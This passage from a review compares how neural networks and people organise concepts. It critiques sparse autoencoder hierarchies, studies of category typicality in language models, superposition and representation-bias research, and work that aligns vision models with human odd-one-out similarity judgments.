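The examples from the nested-sparsity SAE show problems that the measures don't detect. One family groups many kinds of bird and divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, though eggs are not a kind of chicken. It also includes angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. In another family, a *pool* latent has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look different, but CLIP learned from captions, which use the word *pool* for both swimming pools and billiards. The SAE has plausibly found a real grouping in CLIP, but not one that belongs in a taxonomy of objects.

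Other families made little sense. In one, an automatic method named the parent *asheville*, though it responded mainly to birds against an open sky, and its children covered the moon, plants and more birds. Things that often appear in the same photographs can pass the 90 percent rule without sharing a category.

### Is the training method to blame?

The designs ranked similarly on all three image models. Grandien and colleagues infer that the difficulties come mainly from how researchers train SAEs, provided that the vectors contain enough information about the hierarchy. This is plausible, since the derivations of absorption also show that the sparsity objective causes it. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

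The results still depended on the image model. The ordinary SAE's graph contained 2,120 latents for CLIP but only 833 for DINOv2 and 854 for Gemma-4, and the *pool* family depends on CLIP's captions. All the SAEs also used photographs from one collection and had nearly the same number of latents. Grandien and colleagues kept only the 64 strongest latents at each position when scoring, so a parent ranked 65th counted as inactive. Any of these shared choices could produce similar trends in all three models. A comparison with a model known to lack a hierarchy would test the inference more directly.

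No people judged the families, but the researchers did check some of the measures on the labels of ImageNet, whose hierarchy is known. The child was more specific than its parent in 94 percent of pairs, which supports the measure of specificity. The check could not cover the measures of activation strength, because labels are either present or absent. The results also depend on how the graph is built. When Grandien and colleagues instead linked latents by the similarity of their activations, matching pursuit did produce a graph, but only 3 percent of its children were more specific than their parents. The main differences between the other designs remained. It is unknown whether the same ranking would hold for SAEs trained on text.

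### Does a built-in hierarchy tell us about the model?

In the expert design and the Tree SAE, a child cannot be active without its parent, so both would produce families even from random vectors. The existence of families is therefore not evidence about the model. Only properties that the architecture leaves open, such as whether children are more specific than their parents, can count as evidence. The ordinary SAE's graph is more informative because its training does not reward parent-child relationships, and absorption works against them.

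The design of Shen and colleagues falls in between. The number of latents with parents rose from 3,125 before the graph began to guide training to 7,091 afterwards. The extra relations may be real ones that absorption had hidden, or they may exist because training rewarded them. The share of these latents with several parents went from 25 to 24 percent, so the guidance did not create the departure from a tree. Shen and colleagues also found that adding or removing their main latent for a letter changed Gemma's answers more than doing the same with an ordinary SAE's latent. This shows that single latents affect the output, but it does not test whether the model uses the relation between a parent and its child.

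One useful control is to train the same design on vectors that keep the original spread but have no nested categories, and count the convincing families that appear. Another, which Zhang and colleagues used for ordinary SAEs, is to fix the measure in advance and compare real families with randomly assembled ones. An intervention could then test the hierarchical relation itself. If a latent stands for *bird*, switching it off should weaken the model's inferences about both robins and gulls, while switching off the *robin* latent should not affect its inferences about gulls.

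## How closely do language models' categories match human ones?

Most of the studies so far took their reference categories from WordNet or from labels based on it. A model could match those well and still differ from people, whose categories are graded and don't form a strict tree. Researchers who compared models with human judgments directly have reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. One group found that models recover broad categories but capture almost nothing about how typical each member is, while others found that models agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. Much of the difference comes from which part of the model they examined and which human judgment they used.

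### Categories without typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic sets of human ratings, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). The sets cover 1,049 items, including typical examples such as *orange* under fruit and doubtful ones such as *squash*. The researchers took vectors for these items from more than 40 language models and sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance.

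The score at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, whereas most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding text. The much simpler word2vec did about as well as the large models, so this level of agreement doesn't require a sophisticated model.

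The paper's scores for the input layer are hard to reconcile with each other. This layer holds one fixed vector per token, which the model looks up before it processes any context. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for these vectors, but the detailed results for individual language models contain no value above 0.29, and Llama 3.1 70B scores below 0.04 on all three data sets.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine between each item's vector and its category's vector, then compared this ranking with people's. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same.

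| Vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large, input layer | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer for categories | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B, input layer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, best layer for categories | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B, input layer | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for categories | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

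The paper's main text represents a category by the vector for its name, such as *bird*, but the captions refer to the centre of a cluster. The difference matters because Rosch and Mervis found typical items near the centre of their category. The vector for *bird* may be some way from that centre, since people don't use the word in quite the same sentences as *robin* or *penguin*.

A weak correlation with typicality is also compatible with a well-formed hierarchy. In the geometry of Park and colleagues, suppose the shared *bird* part p and the perpendicular refinements for *robin* and *penguin* all have length 1. Both birds then have a cosine of 0.71 with p, so the cosines don't show which bird is more typical. They would reflect typicality only if less typical birds had longer refinements. With a refinement of length 2, for example, the penguin's cosine would fall to 0.45.

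### Are human categories less efficient?

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of detail. They score a grouping C of a set of items X by

L = I(X; C) + β × D

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. It is 1 bit for eight items in two groups of four, and 2 bits for the same items in four groups of two. The second term, D, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, so it grows when a group contains dissimilar items. The weight β was 1 in the main comparison. A lower L means a better balance between having few groups and having tight ones. The clusters found in the models' vectors had a lower L than the human categories.

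But the comparison favours the models. K-means forms the clusters by searching for the grouping with the smallest D, and D is calculated from the model's vectors even for the human categories. Suppose a model places *robin*, *bat*, *penguin* and *seal* at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line. K-means groups the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, which gives D = 0.25. Separating birds from mammals groups the robin with the penguin and the bat with the seal, which gives D = 4. Both groupings have a first term of 1 bit, so L is 1.25 for the model's clusters and 5 for the human categories.

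If the positions came from human similarity ratings instead, and those put the two birds at 0 and 1 and the two mammals at 4 and 5, the scores would swap. The human categories would then look efficient and the model's clusters inefficient. The published result therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's vectors. It doesn't show that human concepts are inefficient in the human mind, or that training made models lose meaning to gain compression. Shani and colleagues also found no significant relation between L and scores on a broad test of knowledge among 13 models (a correlation of −0.20).

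### How much do the word vectors explain?

A decoder's input vectors are poorly suited to measuring typicality because they serve to identify a token for the later layers, which can then add learned information about it. Llama's vocabulary also splits the average test item into 2.19 tokens, and Shani and colleagues averaged the vectors of these tokens. If a vocabulary split *penguin* into *pen* and *guin*, for example, the average would include the vector for *pen*, which is also used for the writing tool.

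Splitting items into several tokens can't be the main cause, though. Gemma and BERT both use an average of 1.65 tokens per item, yet Gemma's input vectors match human typicality less well than BERT's. Shani and colleagues also found no relation between the number of tokens and their results.

The typicality correlations were mostly even lower when the researchers put each word in context, using the sentence "This is a [word]", and read the layer that separated the categories best. But a layer that separates birds from fish well may also represent robins and penguins as more alike, so another layer might have preserved typicality better.

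Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' answers depend on similarity as well as category membership, which suggests that the models have some graded information. The weak correlations therefore show that one simple distance between word vectors is a poor measure of typicality, but models may still represent typicality in another form.

### Inferring a concept from its definition

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, prompted LLaMA3-70B with definitions instead of single words. Each prompt gave a few definitions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and then a new definition followed only by an arrow. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to *moon*. They read the model's vector at the last arrow, in the second-to-last layer, just before it produced the answer.

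The model named the right object 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24. In one test, the researchers included as an example the same definition the model would have to complete, but paired it with a meaningless letter instead of the right word. With no other examples, the model copied the letter. As they added correct examples of other objects, it increasingly gave the right word.

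LLaMA's vectors matched several kinds of human judgment. Their similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for 999 pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for FastText, a set of fixed word vectors. In another test, people had picked the odd one out of three pictured objects. Guessing would match their choices 33 percent of the time, and disagreement between people limits the best possible score to about 68 percent. FastText reached 43 percent and LLaMA's vectors 52 percent, a little over halfway from guessing to that limit. Vectors that use WordNet to separate a word's meanings reached 50 percent, so much of LLaMA's gain over FastText may come from separating the meanings of words such as *bat*.

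Xu, Zhang and colleagues also assigned each object to the category with the nearest centre. This was correct 91 percent of the time for the language model and 78 percent for FastText. However, dictionary definitions often name the broader category, such as "bird" in "a small bird that...". In those cases the model can get the category from the prompt, while FastText has only the word. Removing these names from the definitions would show how much of the advantage remains.

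The most detailed comparison used 52 scales, such as the size of animals. The researchers gave the model the two extremes of each scale, such as an ant and a whale, and used the difference between their vectors as the scale's direction. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. So the vectors preserve many differences between members of one category, but the study didn't test typicality.

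The researchers then compared the vectors with brain scans of three people who had looked at pictures of 720 kinds of object. They fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to the activity at each point in the brain and tested it on objects they had left out. The predictions were better than chance across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Because such a map can use whichever parts of a long vector fit the scans, the result is evidence that the model and the brain share information, but not that they weight it in the same way.

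### Neurons that respond to the same concepts

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, whose activation indicates whether a sentence contains a given concept. For each concept, they scored every neuron in three Pythia models by how well its activation separated 400 generated sentences that contained the concept from 1,000 about other things. They counted a neuron as an expert if it scored at least 0.5. A neuron unrelated to the concept would score about 0.29, the share of sentences that contained the concept.

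Researchers measured the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of experts they share by the number that belong to either. Across 1,000 pairs of words, this measure correlated with human ratings at 0.70 in the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 in the one with 1 billion and 0.79 in the one with 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84. Correlations based on the final-layer vectors of single words never exceeded 0.25.

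The comparison is uneven, because the neurons reflect hundreds of sentences about a concept while each vector reflects one isolated word. Averaging the vectors over the same sentences would be fairer. The test may also be too simple to distinguish the models, as Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest model did poorly on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, yet its neurons came fairly close to human agreement. Sentences about cats and dogs share words such as *pet* and *fur*, and neurons that respond to those words could produce much of the overlap.

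They also looked for a hierarchy in ten domains with four members each. If neurons represent nested categories, those that respond to all of *dog*, *cat*, *horse* and *cheetah* should often respond to *animal* too. In the largest model, 42 percent of such neurons also responded to the parent category. The figure ranged from 32 percent for occupations to 76 percent for sports. It was at most 9 percent when the researchers paired each parent with randomly chosen concepts, and at most 15 percent when they used the members of a random domain, such as pairing *animal* with four kinds of clothing.

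The second control shows that the shared neurons are specific to the correct parent category rather than to any coherent group. But a hierarchy also has a direction. Every dog is an animal, but most animals aren't dogs, so experts for *animal* should respond to dogs more reliably than experts for *dog* respond to other animals. The published percentages don't compare these two directions. Fedzechkina and colleagues also didn't change the activity of the shared neurons, so we don't know whether the model uses them to treat dogs as animals.

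### Unlikely, impossible and meaningless events

People also draw fine distinctions between events. Cooling a drink with ice is ordinary, with snow unlikely, with fire impossible, and "with yesterday" meaningless. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found in *Shades of Zero* that people give impossible and meaningless events almost the same likelihood, close to zero, but can still tell them apart. These four classes can therefore be used to test whether a model represents a human distinction that likelihood alone doesn't capture, though they aren't a taxonomy.

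A language model's probabilities don't reliably distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues built impossible sentences from related words, such as one in which a car gets a parking ticket from a brake. Under some conditions, every model they tested gave the impossible sentences a higher probability than merely unlikely ones more than half the time.

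Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, examined the models' internal vectors. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in class, such as one unlikely and one impossible, subtracted one sentence's vector at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then classified new pairs by which sentence's vector had the larger dot product with that direction. For models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy was about 85 percent even for the closest classes, such as unlikely and impossible, compared with 50 percent for guessing, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026).

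The researchers found the directions using physically impossible events, such as baking a cake in a freezer, but the directions also worked on biologically impossible ones, such as a person about to be born with wings. They also distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. Word counts can't explain that result, but how often each noun appears as a buyer might.

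The distinctions also appear in an order that fits the broad-to-narrow pattern in earlier experiments. During the training of OLMo-2-7B, the direction for meaningless sentences appeared first, followed by those separating ordinary from impossible, ordinary from unlikely, and finally unlikely from impossible. Lepori and colleagues note that young children also struggle with the last distinction.

To compare the directions with human disagreement, the researchers described each event by its positions along three of the directions. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many people would choose each answer, leaving out the event being predicted each time. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B. For the last column, they used the same procedure with the sentence's probability as the only input.

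| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Across three sets of human data, the directions did better than sentence probability and random directions. Gemma's vectors therefore contain information about which events divide opinion. But the researchers used human answers to set the weights of the three directions, so the percentages are not Gemma's own estimates.

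The researchers also added the directions to two models while the models generated text. After "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma-2-2B normally continued with phrases such as *spoon* or *bottle of milk*. With the direction for impossible events added, its continuations included *video game* and *snake*. On average, the text was more surprising with the impossible and meaningless directions than with the unlikely one. This is only preliminary evidence that the models use the directions, because the researchers compared the results with unaltered models, not with random changes of equal size.

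### Why the results differ

The four studies looked in different places, gave the models different amounts of context and asked people different questions.

| Study | Where the researchers looked | What the model read | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | Input layer and the best layer for categories | A word, alone or in a short sentence | Category membership and typicality |
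| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Second-to-last layer, just before the answer | A definition, after several examples | Similarity, membership and properties |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Neurons throughout the network | Hundreds of sentences per concept | Similarity of word pairs |
| Lepori and colleagues | Best layer for each distinction, at the end of the sentence | A complete sentence | Whether an event is possible or makes sense |

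The position in the text matters as much as the layer. A decoder's last layers predict the next token, so at the word *dog* they may encode more about a likely next word, such as *barked*, than about dogs. This would explain why Fedzechkina and colleagues found poor agreement in the final layer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found good agreement one layer earlier because they took their representations at the arrow, where the next word is the name of the concept.

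Some human judgments are also harder for a model to match than others. A model needs only coarse information to separate birds from furniture, but to rank robins above penguins it must order items within a category. Before testing categories, Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed objects that belonged to several categories, as well as categories with fewer than ten members. This left 962 of 1,854 objects and excluded some of the overlap between human categories. Their 91 percent result is therefore compatible with the weak typicality that Shani and colleagues found. Xu, Zhang and colleagues had already computed the centre of each category, so they could test typicality by comparing each object's distance from the centre with people's ratings.

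### Shared concepts or shared text?

A model that learns from human writing should reproduce some human categories even if it works nothing like a mind, because people who think of robins as birds write about them that way. The good results of word2vec show how much a model can learn from such patterns in text. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that bigger and better models organise concepts more like Wikidata, a public database of facts. But people compiled Wikidata too, so the resemblance may come from shared sources rather than shared concepts. Agreement between language models is ambiguous in the same way, because their training texts overlap.

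One way to separate them is to look at knowledge that people get mainly from their bodies and senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Agreement was lower for sensory properties than for non-sensory ones, and lowest for those related to movement. In the odd-one-out test, LLaMA's vectors likewise did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. We would expect this if the agreement came from text. But people blind from birth also learn about colour largely by inference, and their knowledge differs from that of sighted people. A gap in colour knowledge therefore doesn't show that a model lacks human-like concepts in general.

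Invented categories, like those of Sobotka and colleagues, would provide a cleaner test. Researchers could teach people and models the same categories from the same descriptions, then compare how both apply them to new items. No earlier text could contain the answers, so any agreement would have to come from similar ways of generalising.

Such a study could also vary how often an item is mentioned independently of how many attributes it shares with the rest of its category. If a model judged the most frequently mentioned items to be the most typical, it would be relying on frequency in its text, whereas people rely on resemblance. The same materials could include a new object that, like Hampton's car seat, resembles a narrow category but not the broader one containing it. A model with human-like concepts should sometimes place the object in the narrow category but not in the broad one.

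## Which distinctions do networks weight most, and do people weight the same ones?

Two systems can form the same categories and still weight them differently. Several of the comparisons with people in the previous section measured similarity, which depends on both the categories and their weights. A distinction can take up much of a network's representation but have little effect on its output, so it matters whether a comparison measures the distinction's share of the representation or its effect on the output.

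### How a small network sets priorities

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what a network keeps when it has more features to store than dimensions to store them in. A feature is a property of the input, such as floppy ears in a photograph. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

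x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an importance I that the researchers choose:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

In an ordinary network, nobody chooses these numbers. A feature's importance is how much representing it reduces the network's errors on its particular task. Elhage and colleagues point out that a floppy-ear detector may be one of the most useful features for an image classifier that has to distinguish many dog breeds.

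Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to represent three features. The features are dense, meaning that all three are present in every input, and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their importances are 1, 0.7 and 0.49. The network can store two features exactly and always guess the average, 0.5, for the third. The mean squared error of that guess is 1/12 for any of the three, so the loss depends on the importance of the feature left out.

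| Feature left out | Importance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.083 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.058 |
| Third | 0.49 | 0.041 |

The network does best by keeping the first two features. If the third feature's importance rose to 0.8, the network would do best to store the third instead of the second. Small changes in importance can therefore cause sudden changes in what a network represents. In this model, a stored feature has a vector of length close to 1 and an omitted one has a length close to 0, so the length mostly shows whether a feature was kept and is a poor guide to its importance.

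Most real features are absent most of the time, which makes the choice less stark. If each feature is present in only 10 percent of inputs, the second and third can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. ReLU turns the unwanted negative value into zero, so errors occur only in the 1 percent of inputs that contain both. Sharing then adds an average error of about 0.002, compared with 0.015 for leaving out the third feature. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. As features became rarer, the less important ones began sharing dimensions first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions for longer.

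Researchers cannot read importance from a real model in this way, because measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features, which is possible only in toy models (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025).

### Large features are not always important ones

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, looked at how much of a network's representation equally important features took up. They trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 entries, each 0 or 1. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. Each answer had its own output, and the network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists.

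In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured a feature's size as the share of the variance among the network's vectors that the feature's value predicts. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent.

Variance grows with the square of distance, so changing the easy answer moves the vector roughly three times as far as changing the hard one. The output layer can compensate by giving the hard answer's direction larger weights. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that both directions mattered by shifting the vector along each one, which reversed the corresponding answer without changing the other. Reversing the hard answer took a much smaller shift, so its direction had more effect per unit of distance even though it took up less of the representation.

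Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the imbalance arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "at least one, but not both", or by checking for each input without the other. These methods produce different vectors. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

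Features present in half of the examples also took up more of the representation than features present in a tenth of them. This is partly because a feature's variance depends on how common it is. If a yes-or-no feature is present with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the representations with and without it. At equal distances, the common feature has 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8 times, the variance of the rare one.

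This complicates measurements of hierarchy, because broad categories tend to come first in training and to have more examples, and they could take up a large share of a representation for those reasons alone. An effect in the opposite direction appeared in transformers that answered questions about English sentences, where features with more possible answers tended to take up more of the layer before the output. The identity of a noun, for example, took up much more of that layer than whether the noun was singular or plural. By the same reasoning, in a model that has to name species, the differences among hundreds of species might take up more of the representation than the difference between animals and plants.

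Networks do not always favour simple features. In one image task, plain convolutional networks gave the most space to colour, the easiest feature, but networks with shortcut connections between layers (ResNets) gave the most to shape, although both kinds learned shape last. When each picture had three objects and each question had only two possible answers, both kinds favoured colour and texture over shape.

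These differences in size can make comparisons between systems misleading. A common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists. By this measure, a network trained on both the easy and the hard question looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and very different from one trained only on the hard question. A high RSA score between a network and people may likewise come from a few large distinctions that they share, even if they differ on smaller ones that affect behaviour.

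### How researchers find the dimensions people use

To find out which distinctions people weight most, researchers often show them three objects and ask which is the odd one out. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who chooses the flamingo is judging the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The instructions do not say what kind of similarity to use.

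The largest data set has about 4.7 million choices from more than 12,000 people. It covers 1,854 objects from a collection called THINGS. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers have tested fewer than half a percent of them and use a statistical model to fill in the rest. The model gives each object a list of numbers and takes the dot product of two lists as the similarity s of the two objects. In a common version, the probability that people choose i and j as the most similar pair is

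P(i and j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

A computer adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the choices. None of the numbers may be negative, so one dimension cannot cancel another, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together when the third object is a table but perhaps not when it is wine. The invented values below reproduce this effect.

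| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model pairs the tomato with the milk 79 percent of the time when the third object is the table. When the wine replaces the table, this falls to 17 percent and milk and wine become the most likely pair, even though none of the objects' values have changed.

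*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions that researchers extracted from the human choices. Some are broad categories, such as *animal-related*, *food-related* and *plant-related*. Others are materials, shapes and colours, such as *textile*, *spherical or voluminous* and *red*. The dimensions do not form a tree, because one object can score highly on several of them. A strawberry, for example, could score highly on *food-related*, *plant-related* and *red*.

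### What models choose as the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models, including multimodal ones, which also take images. The choices again yielded 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and objects formed clusters similar to those in the human data. The dimensions also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that multimodal models agreed best with people's choices.

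A different fit to the human choices produced 68 dimensions, so the matching number is not itself evidence of similarity. Two systems can also use the same dimensions but weight them differently. If both use *animal-related* and *red*, we still need to know which one affects each system's choice more when the options are a red bird, a grey bird and a red car.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared the weights more directly in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used VGG-16, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, and 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they computed the dot products between the photographs' vectors in the second-to-last layer and treated the pair with the largest dot product as the network's choice. They then extracted dimensions from these choices with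 the same method they used for people.

The network had 70 dimensions and people had 68. Two experts judged whether each was mainly semantic, such as *food-related*, mainly visual, such as *round* or *green*, or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly semantic. The network had many more visual and mixed dimensions, as did four other networks. The visual bias was stronger in VGG-16's earlier layers. A text-based measure of meaning gave a similar result, so the difference does not depend only on the experts' judgments.

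Mahner and colleagues conclude that visual properties affect the network's behaviour more than people's. But they computed the network's choices from raw dot products, which give the most weight to whatever takes up most of the representation. The same procedure would suggest that the small network with the easy and hard questions relied almost entirely on the easy one. VGG-16's final layer could give more weight to smaller, semantic directions when it assigns labels. The result therefore shows that the network's similarities are more visual than people's, but it is weaker evidence about which properties its classifications depend on.

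Different networks share some conceptual distinctions. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* extracted dimensions from 162 vision models and found that those shared by many models were more conceptual and easier to interpret. Dimensions specific to one model tended to reflect lower-level visual properties. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42 percent of human choices, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. These models therefore capture some of the distinctions people make, along with many visual ones that matter less to people.

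### Children and a network learn the same categories

A learning task can reveal feature weights that don't appear in similarity judgments, because the learner must decide which feature defines a category. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories such as *modis* to 24 children aged five to seven and to an image network. Each lesson had six pairs of pictures, and the experimenters named the category members in one, three or all six pairs. Size, shape or pattern defined the category. The table shows accuracy on new pictures after lessons with one named pair, when the pairs differed in few irrelevant ways.

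| Defining feature | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% |

The network was best at size, the feature the children found hardest. When the pictures also varied in irrelevant ways, the children's accuracy on size after one named pair fell to 56 percent, while the network's was 100 percent. With all six pairs named, the network reached 80 percent on shape, while the children had little room left to improve.

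Each of the children's percentages comes from only about eight children. The lessons also differed slightly, because the network received information on whether an unnamed pair of pictures belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" Even so, the features each learned most easily differed greatly, and the children already had years of experience with shapes and names.

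### Restoring the broad distinctions

Human judgments can also serve as training data. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that people organise concepts at several levels, from fine distinctions to broad ones, and that vision models do not capture all of these levels well. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, then used the similarities it computed between images to adjust other pretrained vision models. The adjusted models agreed better with people on a range of similarity tasks and did better on several standard machine-learning tasks.

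The teacher depends on a learned transformation of an image's vector x:

x′ = Wx + b

The matrix W can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes how much each one counts toward similarity. Suppose a network represents objects on two axes, one running from food to vehicles and the other from white to red. A fire engine is at (1, 2), a strawberry at (−1, 2) and a white van at (1, −2). The fire engine's dot product is 3 with the strawberry and −3 with the van, so the van is the odd one out. If W triples the first axis and halves the second, these dot products become −8 and 8, and the strawberry becomes the odd one out. The original vectors already separated food from vehicles but gave the distinction too little weight.

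When a linear transformation like this improves agreement with people, the network must already have contained some of the relevant information. It may have contained very little, since W can amplify very small differences. Adjusting the whole network, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did in the second step, can also create new distinctions.

They also collected a new set of human judgments, called Levels, to compare fine and broad distinctions. The three pictures in a triplet come from one category, two categories, or three. An average over random triplets can hide poor agreement on fine distinctions, because three random objects rarely belong to the same narrow category.

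### Training on eight classes

Networks can come to match people's similarity judgments more closely without being trained on them. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained new networks on ImageNet photographs with as few as eight labels instead of the usual 1,000. To make the labels, they took the photographs' vectors from a pretrained network such as CLIP and found the directions along which these vectors varied most. They split the photographs in half along each of the first three directions, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. CLIP's first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones.

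The researchers then used RSA to compare each network with dimensions extracted from the human odd-one-out choices. A network trained on eight classes agreed with people better than the same kind of network trained on 1,000. For 82 percent of the objects, the eight-class network's ratings of how similar the object was to all the others matched people's more closely. It also scored higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself, although the researchers did not test those differences statistically. Coarse training gave similar results in three more modern architectures. Even with only 10,000 photographs, about 1 percent of the training set, networks trained on coarse labels agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

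The benefit of training on few classes depends on choosing distinctions that matter to people. Networks trained on labels based on the raw colours and brightness of pixels matched brain activity less well than an untrained network did. Labels from WordNet gave better agreement with people's choices than 1,000-class training only when there were at least ten classes. Labels that combined three distinctions chosen by the researchers (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also beat 1,000-class training, but did not beat the labels from CLIP. The benefit therefore doesn't require a pretrained network.

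The toy model's idea of importance may explain this. With 1,000 labels, mistaking one breed of dog for another is penalised as much as mistaking a dog for a lorry, so training favours features that separate breeds. With eight broad labels, most breeds share a label, so those features help little. The network can then use more of its representation for differences such as natural versus manufactured, which also matter most when people judge varied objects.

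The measure also favours broad distinctions. If the objects fell into ten groups of equal size, about 90 percent of all pairs would come from different groups. A network could therefore score well by separating the groups, even if it ordered the animals within one group quite differently from how people do. Mehta and Bonner reported separate results for groups such as living things, but these still compare each object with all the others, including those outside its group. They also acknowledge that recognising narrow categories requires learning more than a handful of broad distinctions.

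The brain data suggest that some of the advantage of training on fewer classes comes from how the network weights its features. With RSA, which uses the network's distances as they are, eight classes were enough to match or exceed the 1,000-class network's agreement with higher visual areas of the brain. When the researchers reweighted each network's features to predict brain activity, networks trained on eight classes only came close to the 1,000-class network, and it took 32 classes to match it. The 1,000-class network therefore seems to hold much of the same information but with less suitable weights. The researchers did not repeat the reweighted comparison for human choices.

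Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, propose that human representations have to support many different tasks. They trained a transformer on thousands of small tasks, such as recognising fabric items or small animals. In each task, the model saw a series of images and had to work out from feedback which property counted. During training it also learned one linear transformation of an existing image network's vectors. The transformed vectors predicted the THINGS choices better than the originals for all four image networks tested, and did better in all but one comparison on Levels.

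A model trained on the same tasks without having to infer each one from feedback usually did worse. Tasks based on whole concepts helped more than tasks based on textures and object parts. The training used no human similarity judgments, but the tasks came from sparse autoencoder latents in CLIP, and the captions used to train CLIP may have carried some information about which properties matter to people.

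### Weights that change with context

The studies of similarity gave each system a single set of weights, but people's weights probably depend on what they are doing. Demircan and colleagues note that an apple's colour matters to someone painting it, while the fact that it is a fruit matters to someone who is hungry. Participants in Ross and Murphy's experiments drew some inferences from the kind of food and others from the occasion on which people eat it.

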